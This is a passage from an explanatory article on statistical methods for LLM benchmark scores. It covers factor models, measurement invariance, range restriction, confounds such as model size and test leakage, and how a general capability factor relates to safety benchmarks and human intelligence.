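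Unlike the linear factor model, this equation allows for saturation. Between capabilities of 164 and 166, the expected ARC-AGI score rises only from 98.0% to 98.7%, so the benchmark adds little to comparisons between the most capable models. Epoch AI includes a language model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after normalization. It estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and publishes a 90% interval for each capability. To fix the scale, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

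*Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that the current version of the ECI gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between language models. Those estimates still depend on a form of local independence, so several benchmarks that test the same narrow skill can make the uncertainty intervals too short.

A single capability also hides differences between skills, just as the factor score does for P and Q. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On an index limited to software engineering, Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167. The LessWrong post *a four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human* replaces the single capability with four skills, which can represent these differences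 but no longer give a single ranking.

The overall scores also change when the index is updated. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, two points higher than in Lee's comparison. New benchmark results or a change in method could explain the shift, which is as large as the gap Lee reported between the two language models. An index like this is still better than an average when many scores are missing, because an average would reward developers for reporting only easy benchmarks. The factor score is simpler to calculate and check when the table is complete, as the Open LLM Leaderboard's is.

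## Checking the factor across groups of language models, benchmark sets and years

A factor score applies the same loadings and intercepts to every language model, so comparing two groups, such as base models and instruction-tuned ones, is fair only if each benchmark depends on ability in the same way in both groups. Psychometricians call this condition measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues against testing AI systems with human tests, calls it necessary for valid comparisons between populations.

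### Structure, loadings and intercepts

To test invariance, the analyst fits the one-factor model to both groups at once and adds constraints in steps. For two groups and six benchmarks, the steps are:

| Constraint | Degrees of freedom | What the analyst may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Same structure (configural invariance) | 18 | Whether one factor describes each group |
| Equal loadings as well (metric invariance) | 23 | The spread of ability, and how ability relates to other variables |
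| Equal intercepts as well (scalar invariance) | 28 | Average ability, and factor scores from different groups |

Equal loadings give ability the same unit in both groups. If one unit of ability adds 10 points to MATH in one group and 5 in the other, a one-unit gap means different things in the two groups. With equal loadings, an analyst can compare how fast ability rises with model size in each group. But the groups may still have different zero points, so comparing their average ability also requires equal intercepts.

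In lavaan, the three steps are:

```r
same_structure <- cfa(one_factor, data = scores, group = "tuned",
                      std.lv = TRUE, estimator = "MLR")
same_loadings <- cfa(one_factor, data = scores, group = "tuned",
                     std.lv = TRUE, estimator = "MLR",
                     group.equal = "loadings")
same_intercepts <- cfa(one_factor, data = scores, group = "tuned",
                       std.lv = TRUE, estimator = "MLR",
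                       group.equal = c("loadings", "intercepts"))
lavTestLRT(same_structure, same_loadings, same_intercepts)
```

The last line tests whether each set of constraints makes the fit significantly worse. With thousands of language models, even trivial differences are statistically significant, so analysts often also check whether CFI falls by more than 0.01.

### Instruction tuning and IFEval

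Suppose that base and tuned language models have the same average ability, but tuning adds 20 points to IFEval scores at every level of ability because it teaches models to follow instructions such as word limits. Suppose also that tuning doesn't change scores on the other five benchmarks. If IFEval scores have a standard deviation of 20 points within each group, the IFEval intercept is one standard deviation higher for tuned models than for base models.

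The tuned models will then look more able than they are. The size of the error depends on how much weight IFEval has:

| Method of comparison | False lead of the tuned models, in standard deviations of ability |
|---|---|
| Factor score with Federiakin's estimates | 0.03 |
| Factor score if all six loadings were 0.6 | 0.21 |
| Average of the six standardized scores | 0.23 |
| IFEval alone | 1.69 |

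The first figure is small because IFEval has only 3% of the weight in Federiakin's factor score. The same shift on BBH, which has more than half the weight, would produce a false lead of 0.55. So analysts using this score should worry less about IFEval than about anything that helps tuned models on BBH without making them more able, such as familiarity with its answer format.

Ignoring the groups also distorts the loadings. In an equal mixture of base and tuned models, the shift adds to IFEval's residual variance, which lowers IFEval's standardized loading from 0.59 to 0.53.

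The test of equal intercepts would detect this problem, because the groups differ only on IFEval. The analyst can then use partial invariance, letting IFEval have a separate intercept in each group (`group.partial = "IFEval ~ 1"`) and comparing the groups using the other five benchmarks. This requires that most of the other intercepts really are equal. If tuning raised every benchmark in proportion to its loading, the analyst could not use an invariance test to distinguish the result from a gain in ability.

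### Evidence on invariance

Nobody appears to have published these tests for language models' benchmark scores across base and tuned models, model families or years. The nearest evidence comes from answers to individual questions.

In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 open models to all 14,042 MMLU questions. They sorted the models into ten ability levels and, within each level, compared the odds of a correct answer between model families. Compared with Llama models, Mixtral models showed a moderate or large difference on 42.9% of questions, Solar models on 44.9% and Yi models on 30.2%. A difference usually counts as at least moderate when the odds in one family are at least about 1.5 times those in the other.

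Some questions favour one family and some the other, so these high percentages don't show that total scores are biased. The models in a family also tend to be fine-tunes of a few base models. Comparing Llama with Solar may therefore be close to comparing it with a single language model, and any two language models have learned different facts.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested whether translated questions behave in the same way for the same language models. They gave 102 models the same 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. For each question, they estimated its difficulty, which plays a role similar to an intercept, and its discrimination (how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability), which is similar to a loading. Between two languages, the difficulty rankings of the questions correlated at 0.50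 on average, but the discrimination rankings correlated at only about 0.10.

This is a clear failure of invariance for single questions, and it doesn't seem to be just estimation noise, because estimates from separate halves of the models agreed well within each language. The effect on rankings was small, however. When Dhar and colleagues chose half of the questions using both properties, the models' ranks still correlated at 0.95 with their ranks on the full test. For a translated version of MMLU, the correlation was 0.83. Benchmark totals can evidently be much more stable than the questions in them, so invariance is still worth testing for totals. The Open LLM Leaderboard has enough entries for such a test, and its table records what kind of training each model had.

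### How the range of ability changes correlations

As in the earlier example of a loading that fell from 0.8 to 0.55, the range of ability in a sample affects how strong the factor looks, even if the loadings and intercepts are equal in every group. Suppose that six benchmarks each have a loading of 0.7 in a group where ability has a variance of 1. In another sample where ability has variance v, the correlation between any two benchmarks is

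r = 0.49v / (0.49v + 0.51).

If we pool a weak and a strong group of models, equal in size and with average abilities three standard deviations apart, the variance of ability rises from 1 to 1 + 3²/4, or 3.25. If we keep only the most able tenth of one group, the variance falls to 0.17.

| Sample | Variance of ability | Correlation between benchmarks | Share of first principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
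| One group | 1 | 0.49 | 58% |
| Weak and strong groups pooled | 3.25 | 0.76 | 80% |
| Top tenth by ability | 0.17 | 0.14 | 28% |
| Top tenth by average score | 0.29 | 0.02 | 19% |

The last row is closest to studying only the leaders of a leaderboard. A language model can enter the top tenth by being very able or by having large positive residuals, and a model that does poorly on one benchmark has to do better on others. This makes the residuals negatively correlated among the selected models. In the example, that cancels almost all of the correlation that ability produces, so the factor practically disappears even though all six benchmarks share one ability.

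Pooling groups can also produce a factor that is absent within each group. If two benchmarks are uncorrelated within each of two equally large groups, but one group scores two within-group standard deviations higher on both, the benchmarks correlate at 0.5 in the combined sample.

Standardized loadings depend on the range of ability in a sample, so they shouldn't be used to compare samples with different ranges. Tests of metric invariance use unstandardized loadings because these stay the same when the analyst selects language models by ability. Selecting models by their benchmark scores can change both kinds of loading.

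Range restriction may explain some surprisingly weak correlations between recent benchmarks. *TerminalWorld* (2026) tests whether AI agents can complete real tasks on a computer's command line. Its scores correlated at only 0.20 with those on Terminal-Bench, which tests much the same thing. *TerminalWorld* suggests that the older benchmark misses some of the necessary skills, but the study covered only eight frontier language models. If the correlation was calculated from all eight, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. In the broader sample of 156 models described below, Terminal-Bench has a loading of 0.83.

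### Newer sets of benchmarks

Most studies of other benchmark sets are exploratory, so they don't test whether one factor reproduces all the correlations.

The exploratory analysis in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, from March 2026, is the most useful comparison for Federiakin's results because it includes harder benchmarks and closed models. Its single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, had loadings from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts) to 0.943 for a selection of GPQA questions. Several skills had a very different loading from the one on the Open LLM Leaderboard:

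| Kind of test | Federiakin, chance-corrected | March 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Expert science | GPQA, 0.652 | GPQA Diamond, 0.943 |
| Broad knowledge | MMLU-Pro, 0.955 | MMLU-Pro, 0.825 |
| Following instructions | IFEval, 0.591 | IFBench, 0.861 |
| Competition mathematics | MATH level 5, 0.567 | AIME 2025, 0.870 |

Differences in the range of scores probably explain much of this. Many models on the Open LLM Leaderboard scored near chance on GPQA, while current models can answer many of its questions. MMLU-Pro now has less room to separate the best models. The two studies also prepared their scores differently.

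The benchmarks would also be weighted differently in the factor scores. The published loadings imply that GPQA Diamond and two programming benchmarks would together have half the total weight, while MMLU-Pro would have only 6%, compared with 35% in Federiakin's analysis. So the new study replicates the finding of a strong common factor, but it doesn't show that the factor is the same one. To test that, a researcher would have to run the same language models on both sets of benchmarks and correlate the two factors.

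*Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (Holm, Hansen and Nielsen, 2024) reports exploratory analyses of five collections of benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor for the paper's own eight Danish tests and two for each of the other four collections. The first factor was much stronger than the second in every collection, with shares from 77% to 97%. These are probably shares of the common variance, since the first two factors add up to almost 100%, so they are probably not comparable with the 75% above. For the Danish tests, the first principal component explains 75% of the total variance, while the first factor's share is 93%.

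Agentic benchmarks, in which a language model uses tools over many steps, raise a further problem because scores depend partly on the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (September 2026) applied principal component analysis to 16 combinations of model and harness on 54 benchmarks. One component explained most of the variation, and including agent harnesses added one further direction. Some specialized benchmarks, such as one on financial analysis, were hard to predict from the rest.

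With 16 rows, the table can have at most 15 components with any variance, however many abilities the 54 benchmarks require. The finding that a few dimensions are enough is therefore partly a result of the small number of rows. A confirmatory analysis would need many more systems or far fewer benchmarks, and nobody seems to have published one for the language models of late 2026. A larger study should record the harness separately, because a good harness could raise scores on many agentic benchmarks at once, which could be mistaken for general ability.

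### Has the factor become weaker?

Krakauer argues that the common factor rose and then fell as developers moved from simply building larger models to specialized reasoning systems. The main evidence is a principal component analysis of four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and the programming test HumanEval) in four periods:

| Period | Language models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
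| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

We can conclude almost nothing from the last figure, 64%, because it comes from only four language models. With four models, two unrelated benchmarks have an average squared correlation of 1/3 by chance. Four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component that explains about 60% of the variance on average, so 64% is close to what random numbers would produce. A strong factor could also produce a figure this low by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that this period has too few models to test.

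The second component in that period has a reported eigenvalue of 1.88, well above the usual cutoff of 1 for keeping a factor. But the eigenvalues in this table seem to be n/(n − 1) times too large, because the paper's appendix gives values for the two middle periods that are smaller by exactly this ratio. The corrected value is 1.41, and the second eigenvalue of random data with four cases would usually also exceed 1.

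Krakauer relies more on a comparison of the two middle periods with GPQA added, in which the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. This corresponds to a fall in the average correlation between benchmarks from about 0.90 to 0.71. With seven models in each period, a difference of this size in the correlation between a single pair of benchmarks is less than one standard error.

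Range restriction could also produce the whole decline. If the spread of ability in the second period was about half that in the first and nothing else changed, correlations of 0.90 would fall to 0.71. Krakauer attributes the decline to real specialization, arguing that the models in one period span only a few months. But the first period lasted 13 months and included models as far apart as Llama 2 and Claude 3 Opus, while the second lasted six months.

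Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance, and 77% after Krakauer removed the part of each score that release date predicted. He treats the difference as inflation from all models improving together. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores on the individual benchmarks. If it accounts for 60% of the variance in ability, removing it from a one-factor model with equal loadings lowers the first component from 90% to 79%, close to the observed 77%. But later models may be more able, in which case this procedure also removes real differences in ability.

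The other evidence for specialization is that most correlations between benchmarks became negative once the first component was removed, with an average of −0.24. This would happen even without specialization, because the five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average from its scores. The five remainders for each model must then add up to roughly zero, and if their variances are equal, they correlate at −0.25 on average. Only departures from that value are informative, such as the 0.59 between MATH and GPQA, and these estimates are imprecise with only 19 models.

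The factor may well have weakened, but these data can't distinguish a change in the loadings from a narrower range of ability. In a related analysis with larger groups, Paquin and Jain estimated the difficulty of the MMLU questions separately for 99 older models, such as Pythia and Llama 2, and for 606 newer ones. The two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.83. If they had differed only through estimation error, the correlation would have been 0.97. Some questions became easier or harder relative to the others, although the order remained broadly similar. A more direct test of Krakauer's claim would be to fit a one-factor model to groups of language models from different years, with loadings constrained to be equal across groups.

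### Several abilities in one benchmark

A benchmark total might also combine several abilities. Paquin and Jain used a confirmatory model with two correlated abilities, one for MMLU's science and mathematics (STEM) questions and one for the rest. The two abilities correlated at 0.965. A simpler method, which corrects the correlation between the two subtotals for unreliability, gave 0.977.

They conclude that MMLU combines fundamentally separable abilities. The statistical evidence that the correlation is below 1 is good, but the separation is tiny. Allowing two abilities improved the log-likelihood of 703,696 held-out answers by 243.6, or about 0.0003 per answer. Differences between the total and STEM rankings are not evidence for a separate STEM ability either. Choosing the top 50 models by total score misses 22% of the top 50 in STEM, but it would also miss an average of 22% of the top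 50 on random groups of whole subjects, and 14% on random sets of questions of the same size.

A single number therefore summarizes MMLU adequately for most of these models, but there are exceptions. Qwen2-72B's STEM ability, for example, was 0.88 standard deviations higher than its ability in other subjects. The models ranged from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters, and such a wide range tends to raise the correlation. If the spread of the shared ability were half as large and the specific parts stayed the same, the correlation would fall from 0.965 to about 0.87, so the distinction between STEM and other subjects could matter more among models of similar strength.

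*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, a Stanford student project by Sharma, Nadela and Matteson, reports that one general factor accounts for 99.8% of the common variance on Humanity's Last Exam. They had 428 questions but only 29 language models, too few for a confirmatory analysis or a test of invariance between model families. Instead, they calculated the percentage with the previous section's formula for the reliability of a sum, using loadings from a model that already assumes a single factor.

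With so many questions, this number is bound to be high. It would be 0.977 even if every loading were only 0.3. It measures how reliable the total would be assuming there is one factor, so it can't be used to test that assumption.

Better evidence comes from the correlations left after removing the factor. These were hardly higher between questions from the same subject (−0.462) than between questions from different subjects (−0.466), which suggests that the subject labels matter little. Both values are negative because the subtraction used two kinds of correlation on different scales, which should affect both groups about equally. But the models answered only 17% of these multiple-choice questions correctly on average, so lucky guesses could hide a modest difference between subjects. Sharma and colleagues also found that the test measures the strongest models least precisely, which would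 make separate abilities especially hard to detect among them.

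## What the estimated ability measures

A factor score estimates whatever helps a language model do well on all the benchmarks. This could be a real property of the model that causes its scores, or the factor could be just a convenient summary of them, and the two interpretations require different evidence.

### A cause or a summary

Federiakin contrasts two theories of measurement. In the causal theory, the length of a table causes the reading on a ruler, while in the representational theory, the reading represents the length. The distinction matters for abilities because it changes what a test developer has to do. A developer who follows the causal theory has to define the ability and then rule out other causes of the scores. For a test of science literacy, this means showing that differences between respondents' scores don't come from mathematical ability, general intelligence or chance.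 A developer who follows the representational theory needs questions that cover every aspect of the ability, or at least a representative sample of them.

Federiakin thinks most benchmark developers implicitly follow the representational theory, which would fit the very large number of questions they use. But people can use mathematical reasoning in endlessly many situations, so nobody can prove that a set of questions covers this ability.

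The one-factor model has a causal form, since ability appears in the equation for every score. But the software calculates the same loadings whether the analyst treats the factor as a cause of the scores or a summary of them, and a good fit doesn't show which it is. A better test is to change the benchmarks. If the factor is a cause, a different set of benchmarks that depend on it should rank the language models in nearly the same order. A summary may change with the benchmarks and only has to be useful, for example for predicting other results.

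Construct validity is psychologists' term for the evidence that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes several philosophical accounts of it. In the nomological account, a construct such as reasoning is defined by its relations to other constructs, and researchers check whether the measurements correlate as those relations predict. In the inferential account, which Samuel Messick advanced in 1989, researchers examine the evidence and assumptions that connect a score to a particular interpretation and use. On that account, a factor score could be valid for predicting results on new benchmarks but invalid for deciding whether a language model is safe to release.

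Kearns relies on two older criteria. Tests of the same ability should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more with each other than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If scores on one mathematics benchmark predicted scores on another no better than they predicted scores on geography trivia, we would have no evidence of a separate mathematical ability. A general factor easily meets the first criterion because all the benchmarks correlate. To meet the second, it has to differ from other things that raise many scores, such as model size or skill with a common answer format.

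### What else could raise all the scores

Suppose that some other variable, s, adds b points per unit to a benchmark score:

y = μ + λθ + bs + ε.

If b is the same multiple of the loading on every benchmark, so that b = cλ, the equation becomes

y = μ + λ(θ + cs) + ε.

If another variable s affects benchmark scores in proportion to their loadings on ability θ, a one-factor model fits perfectly, so checking its fit cannot detect s. The estimated factor is then θ + cs, a mixture of ability and s, where c is the constant of proportionality.

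Increasing a language model's size or training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) improves nearly all benchmark scores, so the factor will include most of their effect. Unlike cheating, they may raise scores by making the model more able. To find out how much of the factor they account for, the analyst needs data on size and compute as well as the scores.

More or better training data also improves most scores, but it probably helps most on questions that require knowledge. The extra gain on those questions should leave residual correlations between benchmarks such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, while the gain shared across benchmarks would look like general ability. This is hard to check because developers often keep the details of their training data secret.

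Language models derived from the same base model inherit most of their skills from it, so some families score high or low on every benchmark. The one-factor model can't detect this because a covariance matrix doesn't record which models are related. An analyst who knows the families can check whether the benchmarks also correlate within each family. If they correlate only between families, the factor could reflect any of the many differences between a few base models.

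Tuning models for one benchmark adds to that benchmark's residual variance and lowers its loading. But the Open LLM Leaderboard ranked language models by their average on six benchmarks, so developers had a reason to tune for all six together. Distinguishing the resulting gains from general ability would require testing the models on a benchmark outside those six.

Leaked test questions work in the same way. Suppose that six benchmarks would otherwise be uncorrelated, but a quarter of the language models have trained on the questions from all six and gain two standard deviations on each. The benchmarks will correlate at 0.43, and a single factor with loadings of 0.65 will reproduce the correlations perfectly. If the leak affects only one benchmark, whose loading on real ability was 0.8, that loading falls to 0.60 and the others don't change. The one-factor model therefore protects against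 a leak from one benchmark but not from all of them. New or reworded questions are a better check. Kearns cites studies in which trivial edits, such as different names in an arithmetic problem, greatly changed the scores.

The estimated ability could also partly reflect skill at multiple-choice questions. On the leaderboard, BBH, GPQA, MuSR and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice tests, while IFEval and MATH require written answers. Skill at multiple-choice questions should raise the loadings of the first four or leave residual correlations between them. BBH and MMLU-Pro have the highest loadings in Federiakin's analysis, but GPQA and MuSR have much lower ones, perhaps because so many of their scores are near chance. Giving models the same questions in both formats would test this better than any reanalysis of the leaderboard.

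### How much of the factor is size

Ilić and Gignac had parameter counts for 577 language models, after leaving out two very large ones. The counts correlated at 0.54 with scores on the general factor, so a straight line accounted for 29% of the variance. A curve fitted significantly better and accounted for about 35%. General ability rose steeply from 100 million to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off until about 20 billion, and then rose slowly up to 80 billion.

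They interpret the flattening as diminishing returns and cite earlier research showing that developers need to increase training data along with model size. They couldn't test this because they had no information on the amount or quality of the data. The flattening is also partly due to plotting ability against the plain number of parameters. Going from 100 million to 10 billion parameters is two tenfold increases, while going from 10 billion to 80 billion is less than one, so the curve would flatten even if every tenfold increase brought the same gain.

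Kearns studied the accuracy of 4,395 language models on 19 BBH tasks and found an average correlation between tasks of 0.64. He then fitted a curve relating parameter count to the scores on each task and correlated the residuals, which lowered the average to 0.48. If model size were the only reason the scores were correlated, the remaining correlations should have been close to zero. However, parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, since two models of the same size can be trained on very different amounts of text.

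Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. He analyzed July 2026 scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations (language models at particular effort settings). The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, and release date accounted for about half of the variance in its scores. After he removed the effect of date from every benchmark, the factor's share fell to 59.6%. The size of this fall is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall), but parallel analysis still indicated a single factor. Zhu acknowledges that this adjustment, like Krakauer's, removes some real progress.

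### Size, tuning and contributors

Hardy and colleagues used a bifactor model to estimate the effects of model size and training on a general factor and on each benchmark's separate factor. The size effects below are for a tenfold increase in parameters. A chat template usually indicates that a model was trained to follow instructions.

| Factor | Effect of size | Stability | Effect of chat template | Stability |
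|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1.05 | 0.97 | −0.22 | 0.86 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| MATH level 5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| GPQA | 0.07 | 0.20 | −0.66 | 0.44 |
| MuSR | 0.04 | 0.07 | −1.03 | 0.47 |
| BBH | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| IFEval | −0.08 | 0.39 | 1.82 | 0.99 |

Stability is the squared effect divided by the sum of the squared effect and its variance, so it is low for any effect near zero, even a precisely measured one. The IFEval factor's size effect of −0.08 has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so it could easily be zero. Hardy and colleagues also describe a small negative effect of size on the MuSR factor, but their published estimate is slightly positive and very unstable.

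Language models with more parameters score higher on the general factor but about the same on the IFEval factor. Instruction-trained models score much higher on the IFEval factor and slightly lower on the general factor. These differences are good evidence of discriminant validity because they involve variables outside the benchmark scores. They don't prove that size or instruction training changes the factors, since developers choose which models to enlarge or train, and those models may differ in other ways.

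Scores on the general factor also vary with the type of language model. Models tuned for a particular domain scored only 0.03 higher than models with no training after the initial pretraining, but merged models, which only combine the parameters of existing models, scored 0.54 higher. A threefold increase in size would add about as much. People may have merged unusually good models, and the analysis did not control for the base model. But merging also takes little compute, so contributors could try many combinations and submit the one with the best benchmark results. This selection would be a form of tuning to the benchmarks, and it would raise scores on the general factor.

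In a separate analysis, Hardy and colleagues divided the variance in benchmark scores among several sources. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43%, the contributor who submitted the language model for about 9%, the model's architecture for 4% and its type of training for 2%. Benchmark difficulty doesn't affect how the models rank, and excluding it raises the contributor's share to about 15%.

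The 9% is the part of the contributor effect that is the same on all six benchmarks, so a one-factor model would include it in the estimated ability. A further 4% came from contributors whose language models did unusually well or badly on particular benchmarks. Controlling for the size of the language models reduced the 9% only to 8%. Hardy and colleagues warn against attributing the contributor effect to individual people, because the contributor label also reflects differences in training data, tuning, documentation and whether the language model was still available.

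### Building size into the factor model

Kearns argues that ordinary factor models mistake size for a capability. His structured capabilities model adds an equation in which each capability f depends on the number of parameters n:

f = w log n + u.

The weight w is the effect of size on that capability, and u is the part that size does not explain. Capabilities then produce the scores through loadings, as in any factor model. Kearns also converted the scores to logits, after correcting them for guessing. He fitted five exploratory factors to the 19 BBH tasks, with and without size:

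| Factor model of logit scores | Chi-square | CFI | RMSEA | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without size | 1,547 | 0.984 | 0.062 | 222,038 |
| With size | 2,127 | 0.978 | 0.068 | 218,743 |

Adding size to the factor model lowers its AIC, which is an improvement, but makes the other three measures worse. The AIC improves because size helps predict scores. It would also improve if general ability were real and size were one of its causes, so this improvement can't show that a factor is only a proxy for size.

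The structured model allows size to affect the 19 tasks only through the five capabilities. This restriction adds 14 degrees of freedom and raises the chi-square by 580, so size must also affect some tasks in ways that the five capabilities don't capture.

Kearns argues against a general factor mainly because the one dominant factor in the raw scores splits into several in the structured model, which uses logit scores and includes model size. In a plain factor model of the raw scores, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. In the structured model, the three largest accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that the general factor of Ilić and Gignac is best explained as a proxy for size. But the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% in the factor model of logit scores without size, so the split came from the logit transformation and adding size made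 almost no difference. The factors were also free to correlate with each other, so a general ability could still underlie them.

Kearns then compared predictions. He left out each task in turn, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and related them to the missing task using the 80% of language models with the lowest scores on it. He used the result to predict the scores of the top 20%:

| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
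|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.16 |
| Principal components (observational scaling laws) | 1.47 |
| Size alone | 3.56 |

The structured model's advantage over principal components is not statistically significant. The model did better on 12 of the 19 tasks, and a result at least this good would occur 18% of the time if the two methods were equally likely to do better on each task. About 70% of the difference between the averages comes from one task, which asks when a person could have gone somewhere. Kearns also extracted the principal components from raw scores but made the predictions in logits, which may have put the principal components at a disadvantage.

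Estimated capabilities predict the missing task far better than parameter count does, so they can't just be proxies for model size. The experiment used five factors and tasks from a single benchmark, so it doesn't show how much a single factor behind several benchmarks would improve on predictions from size alone.

### A causal order among capabilities

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin et al., 2025) examines which capabilities cause others, using the same six benchmarks and more than 1,500 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. After controlling for the base model, it finds that general problem-solving affects instruction-following, which in turn affects mathematical reasoning.

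This result requires strong assumptions. Correlations alone can't determine the direction of a causal chain, because a linear chain that runs the other way can produce the same correlations. Determining the direction requires additional information, such as non-normal scores or differences between base models. Jin and colleagues also assume that the scores are a linear function of a few capabilities, which is doubtful for benchmarks with many scores near the floor. They control for the base model as the common cause, but fine-tunes of one base model can still differ in training data and in how closely their developers tuned them to the leaderboard. Comparing base models also requires measurement invariance across families, which nobody seems to have tested for benchmark totals.

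Hardy and colleagues' results give some support to the link from instruction-following to mathematics, since the chat template raised the MATH factor by 0.29. But the leaderboard's old scoring program required a fixed phrase before each MATH answer, so a language model that followed instructions better could gain points without being better at mathematics. A developer could test the proposed order by training copies of one base model to follow instructions and grading their mathematics with a program that ignores the format.

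### Predicting other tasks

If the factor is a summary, it should at least predict results that were not used to estimate it, a property called predictive validity. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage et al., 2026) proposes predictive validity as the standard for judging any test of general abilities.

One study tested 65 language models from 26 organizations on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. It avoided the Open LLM Leaderboard because most of the entries there come from a few base models. Its factor model has one general ability that affects performance on every question and three further abilities. In each round, the study fitted the factor model to 55 language models and then gave the other ten a short test, choosing each question based on the previous answers. After 16 questions, it could predict a language model's accuracy on 112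 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points.

Most of the information in such a short test seems to concern a single ability. When Krumdick and colleagues chose all the questions in advance, a statistical model with one ability predicted about as well as their model with several on tests of up to 32 questions, and did worse only on longer tests. The 112 tasks were new to the language model being tested, but the researchers already knew from the other 55 language models how hard each question was. The experiment therefore shows that general ability carries over to other known tasks, but not how well a factor score would predict results on a kind of task that no language model has yet attempted.

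Zhu's test is closer to practical use. Four of his 12 benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks that require tools, including GDPval, which consists of professional assignments, and Terminal-Bench. He predicted each of the four from the other 11 benchmarks:

| Basis of the prediction | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and scale | 46% |
| Average of the other 11 benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other 11 benchmarks | 81% |

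A plain average therefore contains much more information about these tasks than release timing and scale do. The three factors reduced the average squared error by 0.037 on standardized scores, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055. But this advantage appeared only with linear prediction methods and reversed with decision-tree methods, which predicted less well overall. The first of the three factors alone explained only 11%. This is weak evidence about a one-factor score, because rotation divides the shared variance among the three correlated factors.

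When Zhu predicted one of the work-related benchmarks, the other three were still among the 11, so the prediction may have succeeded partly because of skills that only these four share. He notes that leaving out all four at once would have been a stricter test. All these studies predict benchmark results from other benchmark results. A factor that partly measured skill at taking benchmarks would pass the same tests, so researchers still need to compare factor scores with independently judged results from real work.

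### What the factor leaves out

The factor can include only what the chosen benchmarks share. Researchers widely use the ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* to measure intelligence. All ten have high loadings, which the paper treats as a limitation because it means that many of the benchmarks measure the same thing.

Adding different benchmarks can reveal other dimensions. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the AI institute Ai2, analysed the answers of 100 language models to more than 34,000 questions from ten safety benchmarks and the leaderboard's six benchmarks. The method used no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure, and it found two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety.

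| Benchmark | Correlation with general reasoning (Ai2) | Loading (Federiakin, chance-corrected) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.97 | 0.955 |
| BBH | 0.94 | 0.970 |
| GPQA | 0.81 | 0.652 |
| IFEval | 0.72 | 0.591 |
| MATH level 5 | 0.70 | 0.567 |
| MuSR | 0.67 | 0.547 |

Apart from the top two, the order is the same, so Federiakin's factor is probably close to Ai2's general reasoning. General reasoning only weakly predicts whether a language model refuses harmful requests. It correlated at 0.32 with HarmBench, 0.14 with WildJailbreak and −0.16 with StrongReject, which all test for such refusals, so it accounts for at most about 10% of the variance in any of them.

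The safety dimension is harder to interpret because its signs seem to be reversed. Its correlations with these three benchmarks are between −0.84 and −0.90, although Ai2 describes language models that do well on them as strong on safety. If we reverse the signs, safety correlates at 0.41 with MATH, 0.34 with IFEval and 0.21 or less with the other four reasoning benchmarks.

A benchmark's label does not reliably indicate which dimension it measures. BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety, perhaps because its questions also require carefully tracking who did what. WMDP, which tests for knowledge useful in making weapons or attacking computers, correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning. Language models with less of this knowledge score higher on WMDP, so the negative correlation means that more able models tended to have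 more of it.

The factor can also miss how often a language model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. An ordinary accuracy score gives no credit for either a wrong guess or an admission of ignorance, so no weighting of such scores can distinguish the two. One of the 12 benchmarks in Zhu's analysis penalizes hallucinations, or false answers presented as fact. Its scores correlated positively with those on the other 11. But scores on this benchmark depend on knowledge as well as guessing, so the correlations don't show whether more able models guess less often.

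## How far the comparison with human general intelligence goes

Ilić and Gignac estimated a general factor in language models that seems even stronger than the one psychologists have found in people for more than a century. The two factors are statistically alike, but they don't necessarily have similar causes. Psychologists disagree even about what causes the human factor.

### Human *g*

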